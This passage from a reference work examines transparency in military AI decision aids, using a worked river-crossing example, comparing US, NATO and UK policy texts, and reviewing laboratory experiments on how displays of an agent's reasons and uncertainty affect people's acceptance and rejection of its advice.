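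Simple rules can detect some of an aid's limits. If a table of bridge loads stops at 60 tonnes and a tank weighs 65, a rule can stop the calculation and alert the staff. A rule can also detect a missing river depth or a photograph that is too old. The supply robot's designers planned a similar alert for when it lacked data on where to find cover from enemy fire. But such rules won't catch data that are complete and recent but wrong. Staff officers therefore need to learn that an aid may be operating outside its limits even when its screen shows no warning.

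### The river crossing, line by line

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a brigade has to cross a river within eight hours, and a decision aid recommends the bridge rather than the ford. Crossing takes three hours by the bridge and seven by the ford. A classifier has identified three vehicles beside the bridge as supply trucks with 70 percent confidence. If they belong to enemy engineers instead, the engineers will have destroyed the bridge by the time the brigade arrives. The brigade would then lose three hours and need another seven to cross at the ford, ten hours in all.

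If the confidence figure is accurate, the average time for the bridge plan is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 hours. The ford takes 7 hours, so an aid designed to minimize the average crossing time will recommend the bridge. More generally, if *q* is the chance that the enemy destroys the bridge, the bridge plan takes on average

3(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 3 + 7*q* hours.

This exceeds 7 hours only when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57 percent, so the aid would keep recommending the bridge even if the enemy were slightly more likely than not to destroy it.

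The commander has a deadline, however, and the bridge plan misses it 30 times in 100. The ford plan always meets it if the estimates are right. A screen that showed only "bridge, 5.1 hours" would hide the difference between the aid's goal and the commander's. A fuller display might contain these lines:

| Item | What the display shows | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the shortest average crossing time; deadline and exposure to fire not counted | 1 |
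| Recommendation | Cross by the bridge | 1 |
| Data age | Photograph of the vehicles: 6 hours; river depth: 40 minutes; survey of the bridge: 14 months | 2 or 3 |
| Assumptions | The bridge carries 60 tonnes; the three vehicles are supply trucks | 2 |
| Rejected alternative | Ford, 7 hours; preferred if the chance of losing the bridge exceeds 57 percent | 2 |
| Expected losses | Bridge: 2 to 6 vehicles; ford: 1 to 3 vehicles | 3 |
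| Uncertainty | Identity of the vehicles: 70 percent; bridge plan takes either 3 or 10 hours | 1 and 3 |
| Missing information | No inspection of the bridge since last week's flood; no data on civilians nearby | Any |

Some information does not clearly belong to one level. The 2014 report discusses an outdated weather report under level 3, as a limit on the system's predictions, while the 2018 paper describes an experiment that counted the age of a report as part of the agent's reasoning, at level 2. For a designer, the choice of level matters less than whether the reader can tell what the age implies. A six-hour-old report of a bridge's position is still useful, but a vehicle could have travelled a long way in that time.

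No aid can list everything missing from its data. This one can display the line about the flood only if its data include the flood and somebody has already written a rule that compares the date of the flood with the date of the survey.

Eight lines are probably too many for a commander with two minutes. The commander mainly needs the task, the two possible crossing times, the expected losses and the source of the uncertainty, because this information may help them find a better option than either plan. Suppose a drone can photograph the vehicles again in 40 minutes and the new image identifies them. The brigade then crosses by the bridge after a total of 3 hours and 40 minutes, or by the ford after 7 hours and 40 minutes. It meets the deadline either way, and the average falls to about 4.9 hours. The aid did not list this option, but a commander who knows that the uncertainty comes from one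 old photograph can find it.

A planner needs to change the inputs and see how the results change. Chen and colleagues use the term "broadening" for the ability to compare several solutions in a "what if" mode. The planner could add the deadline to the task, lower the load limit or move half the brigade to the ford. The list of assumptions would also show which risks the order has to address. If the plan depends on the bridge, the order needs to include a reserve route and assign someone to watch the three vehicles.

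An intelligence officer would look first at the photograph. The officer needs to know which sensor took it and when, what the classifier's alternative labels were, and how often the classifier confuses supply trucks with engineer vehicles in similar light. The crossing times help little with this job, and the 70 percent figure is not enough on its own.

The display lacks the information a legal adviser needs most. If the plan includes artillery fire on the three vehicles, the law of armed conflict requires the attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify that the vehicles are military objectives. It also prohibits the attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The adviser therefore needs the basis for the identification, an estimate of the civilians nearby and any alternative likely to harm fewer of them. The display's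 line on expected losses counts only the brigade's own vehicles. The adviser also needs a record of what the commander saw, because a later investigation has to judge the decision by the information available at the time.

SAT uses only the term "the operator" and does not divide information among such roles. In her slides, Chen lists the different needs of users and evaluators, and of operators and scientists, as open problems. One solution would be to keep a single record and give each role its own view of it. The staff could then trace a disagreement to a particular entry, but separate views would make it easier for an officer to assume that a colleague had seen something shown only on the officer's own screen.

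### What the official texts require

Official texts on military AI vary in force, but none of those below gives an officer the right to sue over a bad display. A department's directives bind its own personnel and the programs they run. Principles set a standard but usually need further rules to put them into practice. Strategies set priorities.

In February 2020, the U.S. Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability is the closest to transparency. It calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle does not define "relevant" or "appropriate," and it covers the system in general, not individual outputs. Good documentation of a classifier's training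 data would therefore satisfy much of this principle, even if the operator never learned why the aid made a particular recommendation.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012, is more concrete. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive's stated aim was to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks, including failures in how people and machines interact.

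Under the directive's January 2023 version, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let the people who command and operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources. The directive also requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with the 2020 principles, which makes those principles binding for such systems while this version stands. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific protocols for testing AI.

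The directive also covers only weapon systems. It may apply to software that points out targets to a weapon's operator, but not to planning software that recommends a river crossing for a brigade. Its rules for weapon controls therefore don't extend to the planning software's display, although a bad plan could cause more deaths than a single misdirected missile.

These rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the aims include adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* adds that the Pentagon must preserve the chain of command. In a letter to the secretary of defense, Gallego (2026) raised concerns about any revision that shortens testing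 or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), still showed the January 2023 version. The Washington Examiner article, published in early September in the week the 90 days ran out, treated the update as still to come. The 2023 text is therefore the latest confirmed version, but it may not stay in force for long.

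The U.S. military's 2026 AI strategy points toward wider use of AI. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes a memo in which the secretary, Pete Hegseth, sets out work in warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations. One project, Swarm Forge, is meant to discover, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. A memo from the secretary carries weight with officials, but the priorities in Shephard's account concern what the forces should build and use, not what operators should see.

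NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under one of them, explainability and traceability, AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The principle is a political commitment that member states have to carry out through their own rules. Like the U.S. principle, the NATO principle does not specify who must understand what, or when.

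The British text is firmer and focuses more on users. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024, and its first part is a directive to the ministry's own personnel. The document puts into practice five principles from a 2022 policy. One of them, "understanding," requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in ways to make this possible. Under the 2022 policy, different roles require different knowledge, which may include where a system should not be used and how it can fail. The policy also states that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. In such cases, the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those who are accountable.

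The table below compares these demands with the SAT levels. "General" means knowledge of the system as a whole, which training or documents can supply, rather than information about a particular recommendation.

| Official text | Force | Level 1: state and goals | Level 2: reasons | Level 3: outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI principles (2020) | Department policy; binding for weapons through Directive 3000.09 | General | General: methods and data sources | No specific demand |
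| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binding within the department, for weapon systems; under revision | Feedback on system status | General: personnel can audit and explain technologies and data | No specific demand |
| U.S. military AI strategy (2026) | Direction to the department on adopting AI | No demand among the reported priorities | No demand among the reported priorities | No demand among the reported priorities |
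| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | General | General: understandable and transparent | No specific demand |
| JSP 936 (2024), principle of understanding | Binding within the ministry | General: purpose and proper conditions of use | Appropriate understanding of outputs | General: performance and ways of failing |

### The operator or the auditor

Most of these demands serve people who examine a system before or after its use. Suppose the bridge collapses under the first tank. With a traceable system, investigators could learn who entered the load limit, that the limit came from a 14-month-old survey, and that no rule had compared the survey's date with the date of the flood. They could correct the fault before the next operation. The officer who approved the crossing would have benefited only if the screen had shown the survey's date that night. An aid could keep a complete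 log and satisfy much of the U.S. traceability principle while showing its user only "bridge, 5.1 hours."

Good displays still depend on good records, because a display cannot show the age of a survey if nobody recorded its date. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recognized both needs in 2016. Chen notes that it listed low observability, predictability, directability and auditability as barriers to trust in autonomous systems.

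Directive 3000.09 helps operators most during a decision because it requires feedback on the system's status, but it applies to weapons. For planning aids, JSP 936 comes closest to meeting operators' needs because its principle of understanding covers outputs as well as systems. Neither that principle nor the directive's clauses described above require that operators be shown the rejected alternatives and projected losses, or be warned when a problem is beyond the aid's abilities. NASA's standard for its crews is more exact about such warnings than the military principles are.

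Officials have a practical reason to favor records, since an inspector can confirm that a log exists and is complete. No document can show whether an officer would understand an assumption in two minutes, so an armed force would have to test officers as they use the display. Before approving an aid, for example, it could give officers a set of plans, some with deliberate errors such as an outdated load limit, and count how many errors they caught in the time available and how many sound plans they rejected.

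## Laboratory experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

Researchers run laboratory experiments in which people must tell sound plans from faulty ones. Most use students, simulated vehicles and advice that the experimenters prepared in advance. Within those limits, the clearest result is that people choose better between two plans when they see an agent's reasons as well as its recommendation. Results are less consistent for displays of uncertainty and for people who only watch an agent work.

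### The two-plan task

The best-known version of the task comes from IMPACT, a U.S. military research program in which one person and a planning agent direct unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles to defend a coastal base. Mercado and colleagues (2016) used a simplified version in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Each participant plays the operator, who monitors the vehicles before a mission and receives four messages, such as patrol reports or notes on what the commander wants. Only two of the messages matter. The agent then recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as a second choice. The operator weighs speed, coverage and the vehicles' abilities, then accepts Plan A or switches to Plan B.

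Plan A was right in five of every eight missions. In the other three, outside information about the commander's intent or the enemy made Plan B the better choice. In those missions the agent was working properly but lacked a fact that the participant had, like the river-crossing aid that had no information about the flood. Displaying the agent's reasons should help most in such cases, and much less when nobody has information that contradicts them.

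### Why researchers need two scores

A participant who accepts Plan A in all eight missions gets five right without reading anything. Another who accepts three of the five good plans and rejects two of the three bad ones also gets five right, but only this second participant catches any errors. Researchers therefore score correct acceptances (the share of good recommendations a person accepts) separately from correct rejections (the share of bad recommendations a person rejects).

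Two scores also distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion, which would raise correct rejections but lower correct acceptances.

A combined score can also hide a real change. In an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues, participants rerouted a convoy with an agent's help. According to Bhaskara, adding the agent's reasons improved the combined score only marginally. But participants accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations, and rejected no more of the good ones.

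### Reasons and uncertainty together

Mercado and colleagues had every participant complete eight missions with each of three displays. This within-subjects design compares people with themselves, so an unusually careful participant affects the results for all three. The first display showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making the doubtful wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

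The table gives the results as Bhaskara reports them, except that the two scores for the plan-only display are calculated by subtraction, using the reported gains. The last column is also calculated, by weighting the two scores by the five good and three bad recommendations in each set of eight.

| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
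| (Accepting everything, for comparison) | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Showing reasons raised both correct acceptances and correct rejections, so participants were judging the recommendations better, not just accepting or rejecting more of them. Adding uncertainty information raised correct rejections by a further 14 points, but the 2-point rise in correct acceptances was not statistically significant. Bhaskara infers that the uncertainty information led people to question the recommendation and eventually reject it when it was wrong. No display showed uncertainty without reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether uncertainty information would help by itself.

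With all three displays, participants made more right decisions than they would have by accepting every recommendation. But this agent was wrong more than a third of the time, and rejecting recommendations helps less as an aid becomes more reliable. With the fullest display, participants rejected 81 percent of the bad recommendations and 11 percent of the good ones. Rejecting at those rates would produce more right decisions than accepting everything if the agent was right up to 88 percent of the time. With an agent that was right 90 percent of the time, it would produce about 88 right decisions in 100, slightly fewer than accepting everything.

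The break-even point was only about 70 percent with the plan-only display, so transparency widened the range of agents worth checking. The calculation does not account for the fact that people would probably reject a better agent's advice less often.

The extra information did not measurably increase response times or workload, whether participants rated their workload themselves or the researchers measured it objectively. Earlier research had found that better performance came with slower and more tiring work.

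The questionnaire measured trust in the agent's analysis of information separately from trust in its choice of actions. Trust in the analysis stayed the same across displays, but participants trusted the agent's choices more with the fullest display than with the plan alone. Adding reasons without uncertainty made no significant difference to trust in its choices. Participants found both fuller displays more usable than the plan-only one.

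Each participant saw only three bad recommendations per display, so a single hasty decision changed that person's rejection score by about 33 percentage points. The averages across participants are steadier, but they are still based on very few chances to catch an error.

### Uncertainty on its own

Reviewers describe Mercado's third display differently. Bhaskara says it showed uncertainty, while Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a U.S. Army summary of this research, say it also showed projected outcomes. A follow-up by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, separated the projected outcomes from the uncertainty about them.

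The first display gave the plan and the agent's reasons. The second added forecasts of each plan's performance in time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The third added what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead. In one mission, for example, it had no information on how long a search for a man would take and assumed it would be quick.

Participants made the best decisions with the third display. Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in correct rejections and that correct acceptances followed the same trend. This agrees with Mercado's result, although Bhaskara notes that the 2016 paper lacks the statistics needed to tell whether the differences in correct acceptances exceeded chance. The experiment had no plan-only display, so it could test whether adding forecasts and uncertainty to the reasons helped, but not whether the reasons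 themselves helped.

One explanation for the improvement is that the third display gave people an assumption they could check. An operator who has read a report of thick fog can see from "The plan assumes a quick search" why the plan may fail, while "The search time is uncertain" gives only a general reason for concern. However, the display always showed the uncertainty and the assumption together, so their effects cannot be separated.

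Stowers and colleagues report that performance rose when the interface showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. Trust did not rise significantly, although it had in Mercado's experiment. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies of this kind, likewise finds that transparency helps performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty may harm usability and trust. An armed force that chose displays by user preference might therefore reject the one that helps users catch the most errors.

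These results also show that trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for counting which recommendations people accept and reject. A good display should lower trust in bad recommendations and raise it in good ones, so average trust can stay the same while people's choices improve.

### Watching a robotic squad member

Other Army experiments measured whether people understood an agent, without asking them to approve its plans. In the Autonomous Squad Member project, a small ground robot travels with an infantry squad, and a soldier follows its status on a display. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested 45 college students (average age 21) in a simulation of the soldier's job. A vehicle icon moved along a fixed route past areas that would hinder or help the robot. The students answered questions, called situation awareness probes,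 about what the robot was doing.

Each student belonged to one of three groups. The first saw the robot's current status. The second also saw the regions that helped or hindered it, which the researchers counted as its reasoning. The third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The researchers predicted that each addition would improve situation awareness and change workload. Neither the situation awareness probes nor the workload measures showed significant differences among the groups. Trust rose during the experiment only in the second group.

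Boyce and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that transparency displays could improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. Their situation awareness scores do not support the second half of that claim, and none of their evidence comes from a sample of soldiers.

But a null result from a small sample is weak evidence of no effect. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 15 members. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is large for a change in display design. The experiment therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

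Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) compared a larger set of four displays and found a partial benefit. The first display showed the robot's basic status, and the others successively added its reasons, predicted outcomes, and uncertainty. Whenever the robot met an obstacle, the simulation stopped and participants answered questions at all three levels of situation awareness. Their perception of the robot's status did not differ among the displays. Their understanding of its reasoning and their grasp of what would happen next were both best with the display that added predicted outcomes, and significantly better than with reasons alone. Adding uncertainty brought no further gain.

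The scores for understanding are surprising if transparency works as the SAT model suggests. Participants who saw the robot's reasons did not understand its reasoning significantly better than those who saw only its status. They did better when they could also see the consequences. Perhaps an icon that stands for a reason means little to viewers until they see how much time or fuel will be used as a result, but the experiment did not test this.

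Trust followed the same pattern as understanding. It was higher with predicted outcomes than with status or reasons alone, and the display that added uncertainty did not differ significantly from any other. Barnes and colleagues do not settle why showing uncertainty helps people choose vehicle plans but not follow a squad robot. One plausible explanation is that an operator choosing between two plans can act on a doubt by switching to the other plan, while an observer who learns that a hazard may be nearby has no decision to make. The displays also presented uncertainty differently. The squad display used half-transparent blocks and shaded areas, while the later vehicle display used a sentence.

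Some summaries of this research claim more than the squad experiments can support. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2016) describes both the vehicle and the squad interfaces and reports that the human-agent team performed better as transparency increased. That fits the vehicle task, where people made decisions, much better than the squad task, where they watched. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015) compares three displays in a robot simulation. It finds that people who saw more information reported higher trust, and concludes that such displays are effective for calibrating trust. But to show calibration, an experiment must include cases in which people should trust the agent less, and check that they do.

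### Identifying targets

Some fielded decision aids perform tasks more like target identification than vehicle planning. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017), a University of Adelaide thesis, describes an experiment by Helldin (2014) on software that classifies targets. Helldin compared people working without the software, people who saw its proposed classification, and people who also saw its reasoning. Performance improved with transparency, but people took longer to decide and reported more workload.

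Mercado's participants did not slow down in this way. Helldin's fullest display carried much more information than the other two, so the difference may come from the amount of reading. Participants also suggested that more training with the agent would have made them quicker and more accurate. Either explanation matters for a targeting cell, where an extra half minute per target can be too long, though armed forces can at least train the operators.

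Chan also describes Miller and Parasuraman's (2007) account of this trade-off. A team of a person and an agent has to balance its competence, the person's workload and the agent's unpredictability. An operator who leaves more to the agent saves effort but knows less about the situation and finds the agent harder to predict. A transparent display restores some of that knowledge, but reading it uses some of the saved effort. On this account, workload results should vary between displays, because reading a good summary can take less effort than working out the answer alone.

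### Seventeen experiments compared

In a systematic review, van de Merwe and colleagues looked for the same effects across all fields where mistakes can endanger people. They screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and the start of 2021 and found 17 that compared degrees of transparency and measured situation awareness, mental workload or performance. The oldest dated from 2014. Just over half were military, and the rest came from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars. Eight of the 17 used the SAT model to design their displays, and nine measured situation awareness.

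Van de Merwe and colleagues sort the experiments by what the participants had to do, which explains some of the disagreement among them:

| Participant's task | Studies | Performance | Mental workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Better judgment of proposals in three studies, no effect in one; response times mixed | No change in any study | Measured once, with contrasting results |
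| Supervise the agent and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly faster responses and better detection of problems, with exceptions | Mostly lower | Unchanged or better |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Hardly measured | Unclear | Unclear, with some signs of improvement |

The first row is the closest match to a commander weighing a recommended course of action, and its results are the most encouraging. No study in the review found that transparency made people worse at judging proposals. Response times rose in one study, fell in two and stayed the same in another, so a fuller display may slow people down.

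In the study in the first row, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked the landing sites that an automated flight planner recommended for diverted aircraft. They checked its plans less when the planner was more transparent. The display may have already answered their questions, which would have saved them time, or they may have become more comfortable with the planner, which would be a move toward automation bias. The number of checks alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

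Few of the experiments used real experts, but some of those on supervision did. Skraaning and Jamieson had licensed operators run a simulated nuclear plant in three experiments. The first two displayed information about the automation next to the pumps and valves it controlled, and elsewhere. Workload fell, and the operators responded faster and detected more problems. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where spoken messages explained which equipment had failed and why.

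In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant, and information about the agent appeared on separate screens. The operators' workload and situation awareness did not change, but they noticed fewer irregularities in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. The type of agent and the position of the information changed together, so either could be responsible. A headquarters would take the same risk if it put an aid's explanations on one screen and the common operating picture on another.

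In another study of supervision, a simulated robot told its supervisor that it saw an obstacle and was turning away. In one condition, it also said that it was turning to avoid a collision. This addition did not improve situation awareness. Most people would have guessed the purpose, so stating it gave them no new information.

The experiments on monitoring overlap with the squad-member work. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display as it became more transparent, which suggests that they were working harder to read it. In another, showing participants the factors underlying the robot's surface-level information did not improve their situation awareness.

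Part of the inconsistency comes from how researchers measure situation awareness. In one method, SAGAT, they freeze the simulation and ask participants factual questions, such as where the robot is heading. In another, SART, participants rate their own awareness. A single experiment used both methods and found an improvement only with SAGAT. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may reflect how confident people are, which would make it a poor guide to whether an officer has understood a display.

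The review supports a benefit from transparency for people who judge proposals or supervise agents, but it cannot establish the size of that benefit. The experiments' statistics were reported too unevenly to combine, so the reviewers counted improvements, null results and declines. Counting gives an experiment with 10 participants the same weight as one with 176, and it can make a small study's failure to find an effect look like evidence that there is none. The reviewers also excluded technical reports, which kept quality controls in place but removed work such as the report by Boyce and colleagues, in which situation awareness scores stayed flat.

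### The gap between the laboratory and the headquarters

Twelve of the 17 studies used non-experts, typically students or members of the local public. Staff officers know more about their task, and it is hard to predict which way this would change the results. Seeing the AI's reasons might help experts more, because an experienced engineer can recognize a wrong load limit that a student would miss. But an expert who would have caught the error without help has less to gain, and may resent being told the obvious. The studies of pilots and nuclear operators do not settle the question, because those jobs differ too much from planning an operation.

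The choices are also much smaller than those in a headquarters. Participants choose between two plans, so rejecting the bad one means choosing the right one, and the task cannot show whether the agent's reasons would help a staff find a better plan. Participants also do not disagree with colleagues, defend a choice to a superior or change the plan halfway through. The experimenters know the right answer because they wrote the scenario, whereas planners often cannot say afterwards whether the plan they rejected would have worked.

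Experimenters also control what the agent reveals. In Mercado's experiment, the recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate, so participants never had to wonder whether a stated reason was false. Barnes and colleagues add that the agent's internal processing in the IMPACT design is opaque to the operator, who sees a comparison of the plans on measures such as fuel and time. These experiments test how people use accurate summaries, not whether a learned system can supply them, which is a separate problem for explanations written by language models.

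An agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight also gives people constant reason to stay alert. The automation conundrum concerns the opposite case, in which an officer stops checking the advice because it has been good for months. A laboratory session of a few dozen missions cannot reproduce that experience. Most of the experiments also do not vary time pressure or the agent's reliability, and Bhaskara recommended testing whether time pressure or extra workload would weaken the benefit.

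No participant faced an adversary. Unlike the fog in a scenario, an enemy may deliberately deceive, for example by disguising engineer vehicles as supply trucks or feeding a sensor false data. A transparent display might expose such a trick by showing that the whole plan rests on one photograph. It might also make the deception more convincing by presenting the false data as a recent and well-documented reason. Students who choose wrongly in a simulation also put no one's life at risk. Fear of a fatal mistake could make commanders read the display more carefully, or it could make them more eager to let the aid decide.

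Few of the experiments test the SAT model's assumption that a fuller display improves situation awareness, which in turn improves decisions. The two-plan experiments measured decisions, and the squad-member experiments mostly measured awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues found only five studies that measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. In three of them, awareness held steady or improved as performance rose, though a third experiment within one of those studies found the decline described above. Participants in the two-plan task may have chosen better because they understood the situation better, or because the display directed them to the one line that conflicted with a message they had just read. Directing officers to such a conflict would be enough when the decisive fact is in a recent message, but much less useful when they have to recognize a problem that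 no message has mentioned.

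## Laboratory evidence on when transparency fails to help

In Mercado's two-plan task, the agent erred only because it lacked a fact that the participant had just read. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia, who design their displays with advice from Australian defense scientists, use a similar task in which the aid makes its own mistakes. Across their experiments, transparent displays helped people accept good advice but did not reliably help them reject bad advice. This is a problem for the argument for transparency, which depends on the commander's ability to reject bad advice.

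### An aid that makes its own mistakes

Each mission in the Australian task involves a choice between two uncrewed vehicles that could travel to a search area by air, land or sea. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could discover the vehicle, and the weights of these factors vary by mission. Hazards on the map, such as a storm on one vehicle's route, raise or lower its scores. An aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. When its advice is wrong, it has left out a hazard or miscalculated the effect of one.

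The low-transparency display shows only how the aid weights the three factors. The high-transparency display adds a bar graph of the aid's calculations, with a symbol for each hazard the aid included and a green outline around the vehicle it rates better on each factor. If the aid has left out a storm, the storm appears on the map but not on the graph. Participants therefore have the information they need to detect the error, though they may have to notice that the storm is missing from the graph.

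In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates complete 100 missions with each display, with at most 25 seconds per mission. The aid gave 75 good and 25 bad recommendations in each set of 100, and the last column of the table weights the two measured rates by those numbers.

| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Right decisions overall |
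|---|---|---|---|
| (Accepting everything, for comparison) | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Low transparency | 86% | 72% | 82.5% |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 86.5% |

Nearly all of the four-point gain came from participants accepting more good recommendations. With either display, they accepted more than a quarter of the bad ones.

Researchers often express such results in two numbers from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of good recommendations a person accepts and *F* the share of bad ones the person accepts, and let *z* convert a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, is

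*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Bias is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

and a negative value means a leaning toward agreement. With the fuller display, average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, while bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39. Participants judged the advice better and also leaned further toward accepting it, and for bad advice the two changes cancelled out.

In practice missions without the aid, the same people chose correctly about 83 percent of the time, roughly as often as they did with the aid and the sparser display. The aid improved their accuracy only when they could see its working. However, 20 practice missions give only a rough measure of how well people do alone.

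Other experiments show the same pattern. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments that used the same or a very similar task. On average, high transparency improved sensitivity, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. But it also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and it did not significantly change the share of bad advice they rejected. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), greater transparency lowered both sensitivity and the rejection of bad advice.

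Mercado's participants, by contrast, rejected more bad advice when the display gave more information. The source of the error may explain the difference. Mercado's agent gave true reasons that participants could compare with a message. The Recommender's graph itself contains the mistake, sometimes with a green outline around the wrong vehicle, so a person who reads the graph and skips the map sees a neat argument for the wrong plan. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of error, but a planning aid could make either. The river-crossing aid, for example, might lack the report of the flood, or have it and fail to use it.

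### When the aid is usually right

The worked example earlier in this reference implies that reasons would help less as an aid improves. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared aids that were 65 and 90 percent reliable. They divided 193 people into four groups, one for each combination of aid reliability and display transparency (medium or high). The medium display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and the high display added the hazards and numbers behind those scores. Each person completed 120 missions, with up to a minute for each.

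An acceptance counted as correct only if participants also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate, so lucky agreement did not count. With the medium display, people made poorer use of good advice from the less reliable aid. With the high display, the aid's reliability made no significant difference. Seeing the calculation apparently let people recognize a sound recommendation even when the aid had often been wrong.

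The extra information did not bring a comparable improvement when the advice was wrong. People using the 90 percent reliable aid rejected 65 percent of its wrong recommendations with the high-transparency display and 67 percent with the medium-transparency one. Those who used the less reliable aid with the high-transparency display rejected 76 percent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the display once they had found the aid reliable, which would fit the automation conundrum. They did not track eye movements, however, so they could not rule out that participants read the graph but misunderstood it.

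The 11-point drop is also less certain than it looks. The overall analysis found no significant interaction between reliability and transparency, so the drop rests on one planned comparison. Each person with the more reliable aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations. The finding that people gained nothing from the fuller display is consistent with the rest of the series, but the claim that reliability makes people careless with that display needs another test.

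### Short deadlines and competing tasks

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. At 12 seconds, people used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy in general but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. An armed force therefore cannot make up for lost time with a better display, although the display may still help at 12 seconds.

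People under time pressure may also rely more on the machine, as *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports for work resembling passport control. Their own judgment gets worse too. In an earlier face-matching experiment, accuracy was close to 90 percent when people had two seconds to look and about 60 percent when they had a fifth of a second.

Competing tasks change the effect of transparency. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) had people choose vehicles with and without a second, unaided task. Without the second task, the transparent display made people's use of the aid more accurate. With it, the display led to faster decisions, higher trust and more agreement with the aid. These results would look like success on a questionnaire, but an officer answering a radio while approving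 a crossing may be using the display as a reason to stop thinking about the crossing.

People differ in how well they cope with such demands. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) measured participants' attention control, the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore the rest. Participants saw advice with no, medium or high transparency. The extra information improved accuracy for people with higher attention control but did not help those with lower scores. Armed forces could use such a measure when they select operators. However, the experiment compared different people, so it does not show whether an officer who normally has high attention control would perform like someone with a low score after two nights without sleep.

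A natural response to short deadlines is to shorten the explanation. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, suggests that a pilot in combat may get more from a recommendation with a rationale, a confidence level and the next action than from an exhaustive explanation. Midwood, who works for Canada's defense research agency, proposes this without data.

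### Higher stakes

Commanders might check an aid's advice more carefully when lives are at risk. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) simulated risk by attaching larger financial consequences to some decisions than to others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but each check carried a penalty. When the stakes were higher, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

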